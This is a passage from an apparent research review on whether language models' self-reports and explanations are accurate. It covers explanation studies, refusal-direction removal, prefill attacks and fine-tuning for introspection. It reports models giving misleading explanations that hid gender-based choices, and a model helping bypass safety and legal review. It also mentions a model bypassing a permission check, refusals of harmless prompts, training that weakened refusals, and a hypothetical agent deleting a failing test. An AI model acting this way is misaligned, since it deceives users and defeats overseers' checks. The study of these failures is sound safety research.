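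Mayne and colleagues attribute the small advantage to self-knowledge that an outside observer lacks. The advantage appeared even in the Gemma models, which don't reason in writing before they answer. However, the other model was explaining its own answer, which happened to match the first model's, and it was given none of the first model's other decisions.

A difference of opinion about medicine could produce the same advantage. A model that considers cholesterol very important will tend to use it in its diagnoses and mention it in its explanations. A reader learns something specific to this model, even if the model never examined how it reached the diagnosis. Mayne and colleagues also suggest that models may have learned facts about themselves in training. Some models also gave the explanation before the answer, so the answer may have followed from text they had just written. A stricter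 test would let the outsider first study many of the model's other answers, as Binder and colleagues did for predictions.

Some explanations were seriously misleading. In roughly 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five readers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. The figure was 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it would not take active measures and making no mention of gender. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same.

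Explanations helped least on such moral dilemmas, where NSG was 6.0 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent on diabetes. Models may be hiding socially awkward reasons on these dilemmas, though there was little sign of that elsewhere. When models judged whether a person had a high income, their explanations were more likely to mislead readers if the similar case differed in education, but not if it differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that complex judgements are hard to describe. They leave open whether explanations would be equally useful where a model has a reason to misreport.

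Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit for the behaviours that CHIVE had discovered. They asked two Qwen models to explain their behaviour, then gave the explanations to five other models, which had to predict whether a given edit would change that behaviour. The explanations did not help, whether the predicting model was Gemma 3 12B or Claude Opus 4.8.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain the difference. Mayne and colleagues used structured decisions such as diagnoses, for which the obvious reason is often right. CHIVE selects for surprising behaviour, so the obvious reason is more likely to be wrong. If so, much of the benefit in the diagnosis tasks came from general knowledge, which would also explain why other models' explanations worked nearly as well.

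### How much would have to change

An explanation may name the right feature without indicating how much that feature would have to change to alter the model's answer. Mayne gives the example of a model that classifies a patient with a blood pressure of 135 as high risk, and would change its answer at 110. An explanation that the answer would have been different at 80 is true but uninformative. If the explanation gives 125 instead, a doctor might treat the patient to reach that level and find that the model's answer stays the same.

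Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether models can find the smallest change to a case that would reverse their decision. They gave seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, simple tasks about income, house prices and heart disease. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so the researchers could collect a model's decision on every one and find the nearest case with the opposite decision.

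When asked only for a change that would reverse the decision, the models nearly always found one, but it was usually far larger than necessary. To push a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, o3 gave the house the maximum size and the maximum number of rooms and floors in 46 per cent of cases. On average, the models found the smallest sufficient change 2.9 per cent of the time.

When the researchers explicitly asked for the smallest change, the models found it 14.9 per cent of the time, and most of their suggestions were now too small to reverse the decision. On the income task, the share of suggestions that reversed it fell from 97 to 36 per cent.

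The models seem to have failed because they didn't consider how they themselves would answer. In 30 samples of written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the researchers found no attempt to do this, and the model often wrote as if another system would make the decision. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised the share of successful suggestions only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent. Poor arithmetic can't explain the failures of the best models, because o3 always identified the nearest of four cases when asked to compare distances. The models' decisions were also stable enough to predict. For Llama 3.3 70B on the income task, 91.4 per cent of the failed suggestions still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question.

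This result is compatible with the higher NSG scores, which compare having an explanation with having none. A reader who learns that blood pressure mattered can make a better guess about the next patient without knowing the threshold. A model might also identify what made a request unacceptable without knowing how much milder the request would have to be to be acceptable.

### Explanations of unsafe behaviour

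Most of the behaviour CHIVE found was simple and harmless, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. One exception was a model that helped an employee secretly bypass safety review and legal oversight. CHIVE traced this to a line in the model's instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". In another case, a model invented a file name because its instructions forbade any text beyond the requested output. Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing.

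Karvonen and colleagues also ran CHIVE on 173 simulated scenarios designed to reveal unsafe conduct. These yielded 1,196 tested claims about what influenced Qwen3-8B and 580 about Qwen3.5-397B. Versions of both models had been trained, mostly on ordinary conversations, to predict the effect of edits. Their skill carried over to the new scenarios, but Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well on the claims by reading the transcripts.

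Karvonen and colleagues also found no privileged access in a separate test. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 claims about one of the two models. The model the claims described did no better on new claims than the other model. Li and colleagues had found such an advantage with the same pair of models in hint tests, and it is unclear why the results differ.

Many explanations of misconduct concern what a model believed, which is harder to test. Karvonen and colleagues mention a recent report which concluded that an Anthropic model had seen its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have respected the check without that belief. To find out, researchers would have to change only that belief, and a prompt that does so is often difficult to design. The conclusion came from tools that read activations, but a model's own statement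 would be just as hard to verify.

### Reasons for refusing and disowning

Models often give a reason when they refuse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified refusals from a range of models and found that 70 per cent cited ethics, while 23 per cent gave no reason. Models learn to give such reasons in safety training. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes replies used in training that contain a stock refusal phrase, an explanation of what is wrong with the request, or both.

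A model can give a fitting reason for a refusal without having identified what caused it. *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026) cites work by Röttger and colleagues on models that refuse harmless prompts because of their wording. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program and says it can't assist with violence. The cause is probably the word "kill", since the request involves no violence.

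When someone else has written the start of a model's reply, researchers know an important part of what caused it. When models in the prefill study by Nguyen and colleagues said that they had not meant such a reply, they usually gave a reason. The researchers drew up eight categories by hand and had DeepSeek V3.2 sort 6,767 of these answers. The table gives percentages within each model family.

| Reason | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
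|---|---|---|---|
| The reply violated policy or ethical guidelines | 51.1 | 13.5 | 8.3 |
| Safety protocols failed | 0.2 | 0.8 | 53.1 |
| The model did not intend it | 27.1 | 53.6 | 10.2 |
| The reply was only hypothetical | 10.9 | 23.7 | 2.7 |
| Poor phrasing | 3.0 | 2.2 | 19.0 |
| All others | 7.8 | 6.3 | 6.7 |

Only about 41 per cent of the answers explicitly cited a policy or a safety failure, so Nguyen and colleagues' claim that the answers mostly invoke safety and refusal depends on a broad reading. Qwen most often answered that it had not intended the reply, which hardly explains anything.

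Gemma models blamed their safety protocols in more than half of their answers, while Llama and Qwen models almost never did, even though all three families received the same requests, the same kind of prefill and the same question. If the models had worked out what had happened, their reasons should have been more alike. Most likely, each developer's post-training taught its models a particular way of disowning a bad reply.

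None of the eight categories covers someone else having begun the reply (the prefill), and only 0.4 per cent of the answers fell under "other". When the reply was harmful, Gemma's usual reason is partly right, because its safety training had failed to stop it from continuing, but that reason still leaves out the prefill.

The wording alone doesn't prove that the reasons are scripted. The model families may process harmful text differently, and the categories depend on one model's judgement. A real internal state can also trigger the same stock phrase each time. Sorting the reasons that models gave for disowning harmless insertions would help test this. If Gemma also cited its safety protocols when disowning a paragraph about photosynthesis, its explanation would not depend on what made it disown the text.

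The direct test of a model's explanation for a refusal would be to remove the reason it gives from the request, see whether it still refuses, and then do the same with a feature it did not mention. There seems to be no published study designed to do this, though a limited search could have missed one. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) planned a related comparison between two kinds of stated reason, but nearly all the refusals gave the same kind.

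The study by Slama and colleagues came close to testing models' explanations, though that wasn't its aim. It found that the models refused more often for some recipients of the money than for others, which their objection to cheating can't explain.

Plainly harmful requests would make a poor direct test, because "it is dangerous" is an easy reason to guess and removing the danger usually turns the request into a different one. Borderline requests and mistaken refusals would be more informative, because a single word or detail might decide the outcome. CHIVE could run such a test with few changes, since researchers can set its screening step to look for any kind of behaviour.

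## What happens to self-reports when the refusal mechanism is removed

If a self-report depends on a mechanism, removing that mechanism should change the report. Two studies applied this reasoning to refusal by removing the refusal direction, which made the models refuse much less, and then asking the models about themselves. The models' reports became more accurate on harmless content and less accurate on harmful content.

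Removing the refusal mechanism eliminates or reduces variation in the activations along that one direction and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Refusal is a natural mechanism to test this way because post-training shapes both refusals and self-descriptions, and because models often cite policy or safety when they disown harmful text.

A changed report is weak evidence on its own, since almost any damage to a model could change how it describes itself. Researchers also remove a random direction to see whether the report changes as much, and check that the model still performs normally on other tasks.

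### Planted concepts

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested harmless content. With the refusal direction removed, Gemma 3 27B detected 63.8 per cent of injections, up from 10.8 per cent. It both detected and correctly named 24.1 per cent, up from 4.6 per cent, and false positives rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

The detection rate before removal is low because the researchers used half their usual injection strength. At the usual strength, the unaltered model detected about 39 per cent of injections, but the altered model became incoherent. The model named the right concept in 43 per cent of its detections before removal and 38 per cent after, so removal did not make it better at naming what it detected.

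Removing the refusal mechanism may not have made the model more sensitive to injections. After removal, its sensitivity (d′) was z(0.638) − z(0.073), or about 1.8. Before removal, the measured false positive rate was zero, which leaves d′ undefined, but a true rate of one in 850 would also give about 1.8. In that case, removal would only have lowered the model's threshold for answering "yes". Sensitivity improved if the true rate was higher than that and fell if it was lower.

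The researchers found weaker effects in four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In these models, they removed the direction only partially and compared the scores for "yes" and "no" instead of grading written replies. At each model's best setting, the detection rate minus the false positive rate rose by at least 14.6 percentage points. But at the injection strength used for Gemma, the average gain for OLMo 3.1 32B was negligible. Each setting also had only ten trials without an injection, so a single false positive changes the false positive rate by 10 percentage points. Removing a random direction did not help in most settings, so general damage to the models is an unlikely cause of the gains.

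### Trained denial

The researchers think models learn in post-training to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this habit keeps them from reporting what they detect. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of 115 models, argues more broadly that developers train models to misdescribe themselves. Its example is a model that denies having preferences but chooses prompts according to them when it can. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues more narrowly that if training produced such denials, they don't show what a model experiences. The same applies when researchers have trained a model to affirm inner states.

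*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested its explanation without removing anything, by fine-tuning five models with DPO on five sets of about 1,000 pairs of replies. In one set, the preferred reply affirmed having internal states and the rejected reply denied it. In another, the preferred reply claimed only a functional counterpart to human feelings. The other three sets were controls. One contrasted emotional replies with flat ones, another contrasted tentative replies with firm ones, and the third used ordinary preference pairs.

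Training to claim a functional counterpart improved detection in all five models, and training to affirm internal states improved it in four. False positives stayed near zero. Training to reply emotionally also improved detection, but false positives rose sharply. Training to reply tentatively had no effect. A more expressive style therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

This is good evidence that a habit of denial keeps models from reporting some of what they detect, but weaker evidence that removing the refusal direction works by undoing that habit. The second claim would be better supported if removal also made a model less likely to deny having feelings in ordinary conversation.

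The detection circuit seems to survive removal of the refusal mechanism. The strongest gate feature, which pushes Gemma towards "no", still responded to injections in the same way. This fits the idea that removal affects the report rather than the detection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* likewise found that changing its gate heads could suppress a report even when other heads supplied the position of the injection. But some features that carry evidence of an injection became less closely related to detection in Gemma, so removal may also let the model reach "yes" through new mechanisms.

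Other obstacles to accurate self-reports remain after a model's denials are removed. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injected a direction associated with descriptions of pain into Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models. The models had to choose what had changed from five options: pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing. Ferrara tested the Qwen models with and without an adapter, a small set of added weights that earlier researchers had trained to remove the stock reply that an AI does not feel.

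Qwen2.5 32B named the injected pain in none of 2,880 trials, with or without the adapter. Removing the trained denial shifted its answers towards a single non-emotional option, even without an injection. A simple classifier could separate pain from sadness in the activations with at least 98 per cent accuracy, so the information was present there.

In these trials, Ferrara stopped the injection before the question, which could have made the task harder. Even when he kept it active throughout, at about the strength used in earlier work, no model named pain in more than 1.9 per cent of trials. Using the adapter is not the same as removing the refusal direction, and naming a state is harder than noticing one. Still, the result shows that a model can stop giving its stock denial and still fail to report its state accurately.

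### Harmful replies

Nguyen and colleagues removed the refusal direction from six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, then asked again whether each model had meant its reply. On prompts where the prefill had changed the reply's safety, the recognition gap between natural and prefilled outputs was then within 6 points of zero in every model. In Qwen3-14B, the gap fell by 73.9 points. The estimate for Qwen3-32B is the least certain, by about 17 points, because it is based on only 119 prompts.

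The table gives the gaps over all prompts, in percentage points, and leaves out Qwen3-32B, whose gap was already close to zero. The last column gives the average gap after removing each of ten random directions instead.

| Model | Unaltered | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.6 | −0.1 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | −1.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.8 | 0.5 | −3.1 |
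| Gemma 3 12B | 10.1 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.1 | 2.4 | 17.6 |

Removing a random direction produced 60 to 72 per cent of the reduction that removing the refusal direction did in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, and it closed the gap completely in Qwen3-14B. The answer to this question is probably easy to disturb, since a short personality description also removed the gap in most of the models. Neither kind of removal caused general damage, as shown by scores on a broad knowledge test, which changed by at most 2.1 points.

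Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction is enough to account for the gap, but that the gap also depends on other things. The evidence for a specific link to refusal is clearest in Gemma 3 27B, where removing a random direction left the gap at or above its original size. But the gap in that model was small, and the removal was not clean.

Neither of these two Gemma models met even a relaxed version of the researchers' limit on how much removal could change responses to harmless prompts. The change was about 1.5 times the relaxed limit in Gemma 3 27B and 3.6 times in Gemma 3 12B, so removal affected more than refusal. After removal, Gemma 3 12B claimed only about 18 per cent of its outputs as its own, whether or not someone else had begun them. Its rate of harmful replies rose by only 10.6 percentage points. The closing of the gap between the two kinds of output is therefore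 poor evidence about refusal.

In Llama 3.1 8B and the two smaller Qwen models, the gap closed mainly because the models claimed more of the prefilled outputs, by about 32 percentage points. Removal also changed their natural outputs. Unaltered models mostly refuse these prompts, but models without their refusal direction often write harmful text without a prefill. This allows something close to the comparison missing earlier, between harmful text that a model began itself and harmful text that someone else began. Llama claimed 60.6 per cent of its outputs in both cases. These results show no sign that it can recognise its own words independently of refusal, although removal could have destroyed such an ability.

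Measurements at the follow-up question suggest that the refusal direction affects some models' answers more directly than others'. Activation along this direction was 22 per cent stronger after a prefilled reply than after a natural one in Qwen3-8B, and 9 per cent stronger in Qwen3-14B. These are also the models whose gaps vanished when the prefill was harmless. Llama 3.1 8B and the two Gemma models showed no clear difference, so if removing the direction affected their answers through refusal, it probably did so earlier in the conversation.

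### Explaining the opposite effects

Both studies tested Gemma 3 27B, so their results for that model can be compared. Each score is the difference between two rates, in percentage points.

| | Planted harmless concept | Harmful text begun by someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Detection minus false positives | Recognition gap |
| Unaltered model | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Refusal direction removed | 56.5 | 2.4 |
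| Random direction removed | No gain in most settings | 17.6 |

The choice of model therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the two groups removed the direction in different ways and asked different questions.

One possibility is that refusal affects the two tasks at different points. An injection leaves a trace that does not depend on refusal, but trained denial keeps the model from reporting it. With a harmful prefill, the model may have no usable trace of who wrote the text, so its readiness to refuse such content is its only evidence that it did not write the text. Removing refusal would then let the model report the injection in the first task but remove its evidence in the second. This explanation fits the Qwen models well but Gemma 3 27B less well, because Gemma disowned irrelevant harmless text even more often than harmful text.

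A simpler explanation is that a model that refuses less may also agree more readily, without any change in self-knowledge. This would raise its score on the injection test, where "Yes, I detect an injected thought" is correct after an injection, and lower its score on the prefill test, where "Yes, I meant to say that" is wrong after a prefill. The extra false positives in the injection test are consistent with this explanation. But Gemma 3 27B claimed to have meant fewer of its natural outputs after removal (42.6 per cent, down from 48.5), which a general shift towards agreement would not produce. More of those outputs may have been harmful by then, so this result does not rule out the explanation.

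### Perpendicular directions

Some researchers have looked in a model's activations for the relation between refusal and self-description. Dadfar (2026), in *When Models Examine Themselves*, derived a direction for introspective language from the word "glint". Llama 3.1 8B wrote the word both while examining its own processing and while describing sunlight on a lake. The direction is the average difference between its activations in the two settings. The direction also separated 20 introspective prompts from 20 others that did not contain the word. Adding it to the activations made the model use more introspective vocabulary.

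In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, this direction was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.063. This is compatible with refusal and introspective language being separate, but it is weak evidence because most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. It also does not rule out a causal link. In Gemma 3 27B, the axis that separates detected from undetected concepts is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction too (cosine similarity −0.09), yet removing the refusal direction raised detection almost sixfold.

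Dadfar also reports that adding the introspective direction does not weaken refusals, but this check used only three harmful prompts. A model that complied with half of such prompts would still refuse all three one time in eight.

Self-reports with more introspective vocabulary are not necessarily more accurate. Dadfar argues that they are, because Llama used words such as "loop" more often (a correlation of 0.44) in runs where the size of its activations at one token better predicted the size at the next. There was no such correlation when the model was describing other things. But each run asked for 1,000 numbered observations, and repetitive text could produce both the vocabulary and the regular activations.

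### A test that would decide

Researchers could give one model both tests, each with harmless and harmful content, before and after the same removal. The explanations make different predictions:

- If trained denial hides detections and harm is the only clue to a prefill, removal should improve the detection of harmless and harmful concepts alike, and reduce recognition only for harmful prefills.
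- If removal mainly makes the model more agreeable, it should answer "yes" more often in every case, including trials with no injection or prefill.
- If the subject of the report is what matters, removal should make reports about harmful content worse in both tests and reports about harmless content better in both.

The harmless prefills would have to answer the user's question. Researchers would also need to check that the vectors for harmful concepts don't overlap with the refusal direction, since removing that direction could otherwise erase part of the injected vectors. It would also help to ask the model whether anyone had tampered with its reply, because the correct answer after a prefill would be "yes."

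Nguyen and colleagues tested harmless prefills only before removing the refusal direction, when Gemma 3 27B had a gap of 34.2 points. A first step would be to repeat that test after removal, which needs only one more run. If most of the gap remained, the model would have some way of rejecting text it did not write that does not depend on refusal, even if it only detects that the text is off-topic.

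## Training models to report on themselves

Models' self-reports without specific training may be poor partly because ordinary training doesn't require accurate ones. Developers reward a model for good replies, not for correct statements about what it computes or how it tends to behave. Several groups have tried to change this by measuring a fact about a model and then fine-tuning the model to state it, as Binder and colleagues did for short predictions.

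Training a model to report on itself can make its reports more accurate without making them introspective, because the model may learn to infer the answer from clues in the question. The training also changes weights that affect everything else the model does, and in at least two studies it made models more willing to produce harmful text.

### Explaining internal computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used existing research tools to establish facts about how a target model works, then trained "explainer" models to state those facts. A target can be its own explainer. There were three tasks:

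- **Features:** the explainer receives a direction from the target's activations in place of a word and describes the text that activates it, such as "city names".
- **Patching:** the researchers run the target on "Paris is the capital of" but replace some of its activations with those from the same phrase about Rome. The explainer predicts whether the next word changes, and to what.
- **Hints:** the target answers an exam question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: B". The explainer predicts whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what.

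Training greatly improved Qwen3-8B's reports on itself. On the hint task, it exactly predicted its own behaviour 83.4 per cent of the time, up from 8.9 per cent before training. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same facts about Qwen, reached 58.1 per cent. On the patching task, Qwen's score rose from 5.0 to 64.0 per cent, and Llama reached 54.1 per cent.

The target model for the features task was Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives two scores out of 100. The first measures how well descriptions of new features match reference descriptions. The second measures how well a description predicts where a direction is active, using whole activations, which the training didn't include.

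| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without explanation training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The last row shows the best of five attempts per item, which makes the result look better than a single attempt would. Even so, training helped mostly on features like those in the training set, and much less on whole activations.

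Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier release of the target model, explained the target as well as the target explained itself. Li and colleagues also report that explainers do better the more their activations resemble the target's, so the advantage could come from similarity, as Song and colleagues found for judgements about language. The hint and patching tasks don't rule this out, because they compared Qwen only with Llama, which is not a close relative. Karvonen and colleagues later found no advantage for self-explanation with the same two models and more varied changes to the prompt.

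In the features and patching tasks, the explainer receives the activations as part of its input, so it interprets a state it is given rather than reporting the state it is in. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) therefore places the method partway between self-report and an external decoder. The target is also a frozen copy, while the explainer's weights change during training, so by the end the explainer is describing an earlier version of itself.

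### Detecting changes to the activations

Training on injected concepts avoids both problems, because the researchers change the activations of the model that has to report. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, first showed why a yes-or-no question would be a poor training target for small models. In Llama 3.1 8B, an injection shifted answers towards "yes" by almost exactly the same amount whether the question was about an injected thought or an obvious falsehood, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999.

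They therefore trained models to say which of ten sentences had received an injection. Averaged over layers and strengths, accuracy rose from 9.6 per cent, which is no better than guessing, to 60.6 per cent for Llama 1B, the smallest model. It rose from 14.4 to 34.7 per cent for Llama 3B and from 16.8 to 28.3 per cent for Llama 8B. The two larger models had already scored 100 per cent at their best settings before training, so they mainly learned to use an existing ability in more conditions. Llama 1B reached only 14.9 per cent when trained with random vectors instead of concepts, and 28.2 per cent when the training injections were always at the same layer.

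Hahami and colleagues report that the skill transferred to another task, in which the model had to say which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. Llama 1B's average score rose from 30.2 to 52.2 per cent, but guessing would give 50. The model reached 100 per cent at its best setting, up from 49.9, so there was some transfer. But the 52.2 per cent came from a version that had also learned to name the injected concept. The version that scored 60.6 per cent on the original task scored 47.8 per cent on this one.

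In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to report when a concept had been injected and to name it. They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The training data also included trials with no injection, with random vectors, and with prompts that suggested the wrong concept.

On the new concepts, Qwen 2.5 32B's detection rate rose from 7.9 to 95.5 per cent, and it named the right concept in 71.2 per cent of trials. Five of the seven models detected more than 85 per cent of injections, but Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3 per cent. None of the seven gave a false alarm in this test, although Gemma 2 9B gave false alarms in 4 to 6 per cent of trials in a later test.

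The skill did not extend to every kind of intervention. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa computed vectors by other methods, Gemma detected 89 to 96 per cent of those that pointed in nearly the same direction as the training vectors (cosine similarity of about 0.8 or more), but at most 9 per cent of those with a similarity below 0.3. It also correctly ignored 94 per cent of random vectors. Training had therefore taught Gemma to detect a certain family of directions. By contrast, the untrained models that Lederman and Mahowald studied often noticed that something was unusual without identifying it.

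Detecting an injection did not help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and the steering succeeded 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points more often after the training than before. This was partly because strong steering often made the untrained models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

### Disowning harmful text

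Nguyen and colleagues applied the same idea to harmful output. They trained nine of their ten models to claim natural replies and disown replies that someone else had begun with a harmful prefill. They drew the training prompts from three of their four collections and tested the models on the 584 prompts in the fourth.

They compared supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers, DPO on pairs of its correct and incorrect answers, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model answered each question several times, and training favoured the answers that a classifier scored highest. The table gives the recognition gap, in percentage points, for models with at least 8 billion parameters.

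| Model | Before | Supervised | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.7 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.8 | 29.1 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 14.7 | 18.3 | 25.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.9 | 63.0 | 70.5 | 66.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.6 | 11.5 | 17.1 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Every method widened the gap in all six models, though sometimes only slightly. Results for smaller models were erratic. Llama 3.2 3B's gap started at 2.7 points, then grew to 64.7 with DPO but shrank to 1.9 with supervised fine-tuning.

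The gap grew mostly because models claimed more of their natural replies. After supervised fine-tuning, for example, Llama 3.1 8B claimed 79.5 per cent of them, up from 39.9, while its claims on prefilled replies fell only from 19.2 to 16.4 per cent. This makes the model more accurate about its own replies, but does little to help it flag harmful text that someone else began. The Gemma models trained with DPO were an exception. For Gemma 3 27B, claims on prefilled replies fell by 18.5 points, while claims on natural replies rose by only 6.5.

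A model could do well on much of the training by claiming safe text as its own and disowning harmful text, as the Qwen models seemed to do before training, so even a large gap would not show that it had learned to recognise its own words. Repeating the harmless-prefill test on the trained models would show whether they had learned anything more.

The models did not become better at saying whether someone had tampered with a reply, though they should have if they had learned to recognise prefills. Llama 3.1 8B's gap on that question fell from 12.7 points to between 0 and 5.3, and Gemma 3 12B's from 21.2 to between 13.2 and 16.4. Gemma 3 27B, which already reported tampering more often in its own replies, got worse. The Qwen models still almost always denied tampering.

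A habit of saying "yes" or "no" might explain part of this. After a prefill, the training favoured answers that amount to "no, I didn't mean that", but the correct answer to the tampering question is "yes", so a model that had learned when to begin with "no" would do worse on this second question. Nguyen and colleagues conclude only that the models learned a behaviour specific to the wording of the first question.

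### Weaker refusals

The training also made most models easier to lead into harmful output. Nguyen and colleagues measured how often a prefill resulted in a harmful reply, using a small safety model as the judge. For Gemma 3 27B, the rate rose from 39.6 to 68.2 per cent after GRPO, and by about 27 points after each of the other two methods. Llama 3.1 8B was the only model whose rate fell with all three methods.

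The size of the effect depends on the judge. When a larger safety model judged the same replies, Gemma 3 27B's rate still rose by about 23 points, but no other model's rose by more than 6.5. For Gemma 3 4B, the increase shrank from more than 26 points to at most 6, because the larger judge rated many more of its pre-training replies as harmful. Llama's small decreases became small increases. The increase was therefore widespread but mostly modest, and severe only for Gemma 3 27B.

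Training a model to answer, in a second turn, whether it meant a prefilled reply can also change how it continues after a prefill in the first turn, even though the training never rewards harmful text. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a language model uses the same weights at every position in a text. To answer the question, the model uses activations that those weights computed while processing the reply. Training compares only the final answer with the desired one, but it reduces the error by adjusting weights that also determine how the model continues after a prefill.

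This explains how the side effect is possible, but not why it usually favours harmful replies. It also doesn't show that learning to self-report is responsible. Supervised fine-tuning widened Qwen3-8B's recognition gap by 0.3 points and DPO widened it by 28.2. Yet both increased harmful replies by about the same amount (14.0 and 13.4 points, or 6.0 and 6.5 with the larger judge). The increase may come from fine-tuning on these conversations, regardless of what the model learns from them. Training on the same conversations with randomly assigned answers would test this.

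Training a model to report on itself can weaken its refusals even when the training data contains no harmful conversations. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained models on concept names and general instructions. Their best detector, Qwen 2.5 32B, then complied with 23 per cent of 100 harmful requests without any steering, compared with 1 per cent before training. When they added a vector that favours compliance, the trained model complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original at every strength. They cite earlier findings that even light fine-tuning can erode refusals.

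In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, the models still mostly refused harmful requests without a prefill. With the larger judge, harmful replies rose by less than 5 points in every model except Gemma 3 4B. The detection training seems to have been more disruptive in general. Gemma 2 9B's score on mathematical word problems fell from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent, although reducing the strength of the added weights to 70 per cent raised it back to 66.5 per cent and kept detection at 77 per cent.

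Fine-tuning a model to detect injected concepts might work partly by suppressing refusal and the habit of denial that accompanies it. Removing the refusal direction made Gemma 3 27B report far more injected concepts without any training. Researchers could check whether activation along the refusal direction falls as detection improves. Capability tests would not reveal weaker refusals. Hahami and colleagues, for example, tested general knowledge and pronoun interpretation, and a model could do well on both while refusing less.

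### A behaviour that moves

Training a model to describe its own tendencies may also change those tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar, who had found that prompted self-reports were mostly generic, fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. They chose the tendency to say yes, a trait on which models differ. They asked about each behaviour in two forms, one where "yes" affirms it and one where "no" does, and measured the trait as how much more often a model affirmed the behaviour in the "yes" form.

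During training, a model saw several example questions and had to predict how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes". The table gives results for 40 new categories of question. The figures are correlations between a model's predictions and its behaviour, except in the last column, which shows how far the trait itself moved.

| Model | Before training | After training, new behaviour | After training, old behaviour | Change in behaviour |
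|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting themselves. Blandfort and Pawar warn that a model whose behaviour has changed may still partly describe its old behaviour, with Llama as their main example. Qwen is a better example in their figures, because its predictions matched its old behaviour more closely than its new behaviour. Llama's behaviour changed most, but its predictions matched the new behaviour better. Llama's behaviour may have moved towards its predictions, which would make its self-report accurate without Llama having observed anything about itself.

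The gains barely extended to the nine evaluations in the main study. Self-reports about demographic bias improved in all four models. But for three of them, predictions based only on other models' behaviour also improved, because training had made the models more typical. Subtracting that change left gains in correlation of 0.07 to 0.29. Self-reports about sycophancy and exam accuracy did not improve consistently.

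Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on Binder's task of predicting a feature of a single reply. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, and three other models improved too. But the average correlation between Llama's general self-reports and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. A model can therefore learn to predict features of single replies without learning to report how it generally behaves.

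Geiping argues that the correct answers used in training should be updated as the model changes. If they describe an older copy, the model can learn them only by inferring them from the text, not by accessing its own internal states. He therefore remeasured internal states during training and chose ones that the text does not reveal. Some models divide each layer into many small networks called experts and send each token to a few of them. Geiping trained models to name the expert that ranked highest for a given word. For one of the models, a guess would be correct only about once in 256 tries.

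He reports that models can learn to answer such questions without losing other abilities. He calls the skill proprioception, after the sense of where one's limbs are, to distinguish it from introspection. Expert rankings have no moral significance, so no answer would flatter the model. This makes them good test material, but it also means that success would not show that a model could report a harm-related state as accurately.

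### Admitting misconduct

An honest admission requires a model to have information about what it did and to state it, and training could improve either. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program, and the agent deletes a test that the program fails. If the user later asks whether it cut corners, the agent can reread its log, find the deletion and admit it. The admission is useful because the user may never read the log. But it doesn't meet Lindsey's internality criterion, and a second model could make the same report from the same log.

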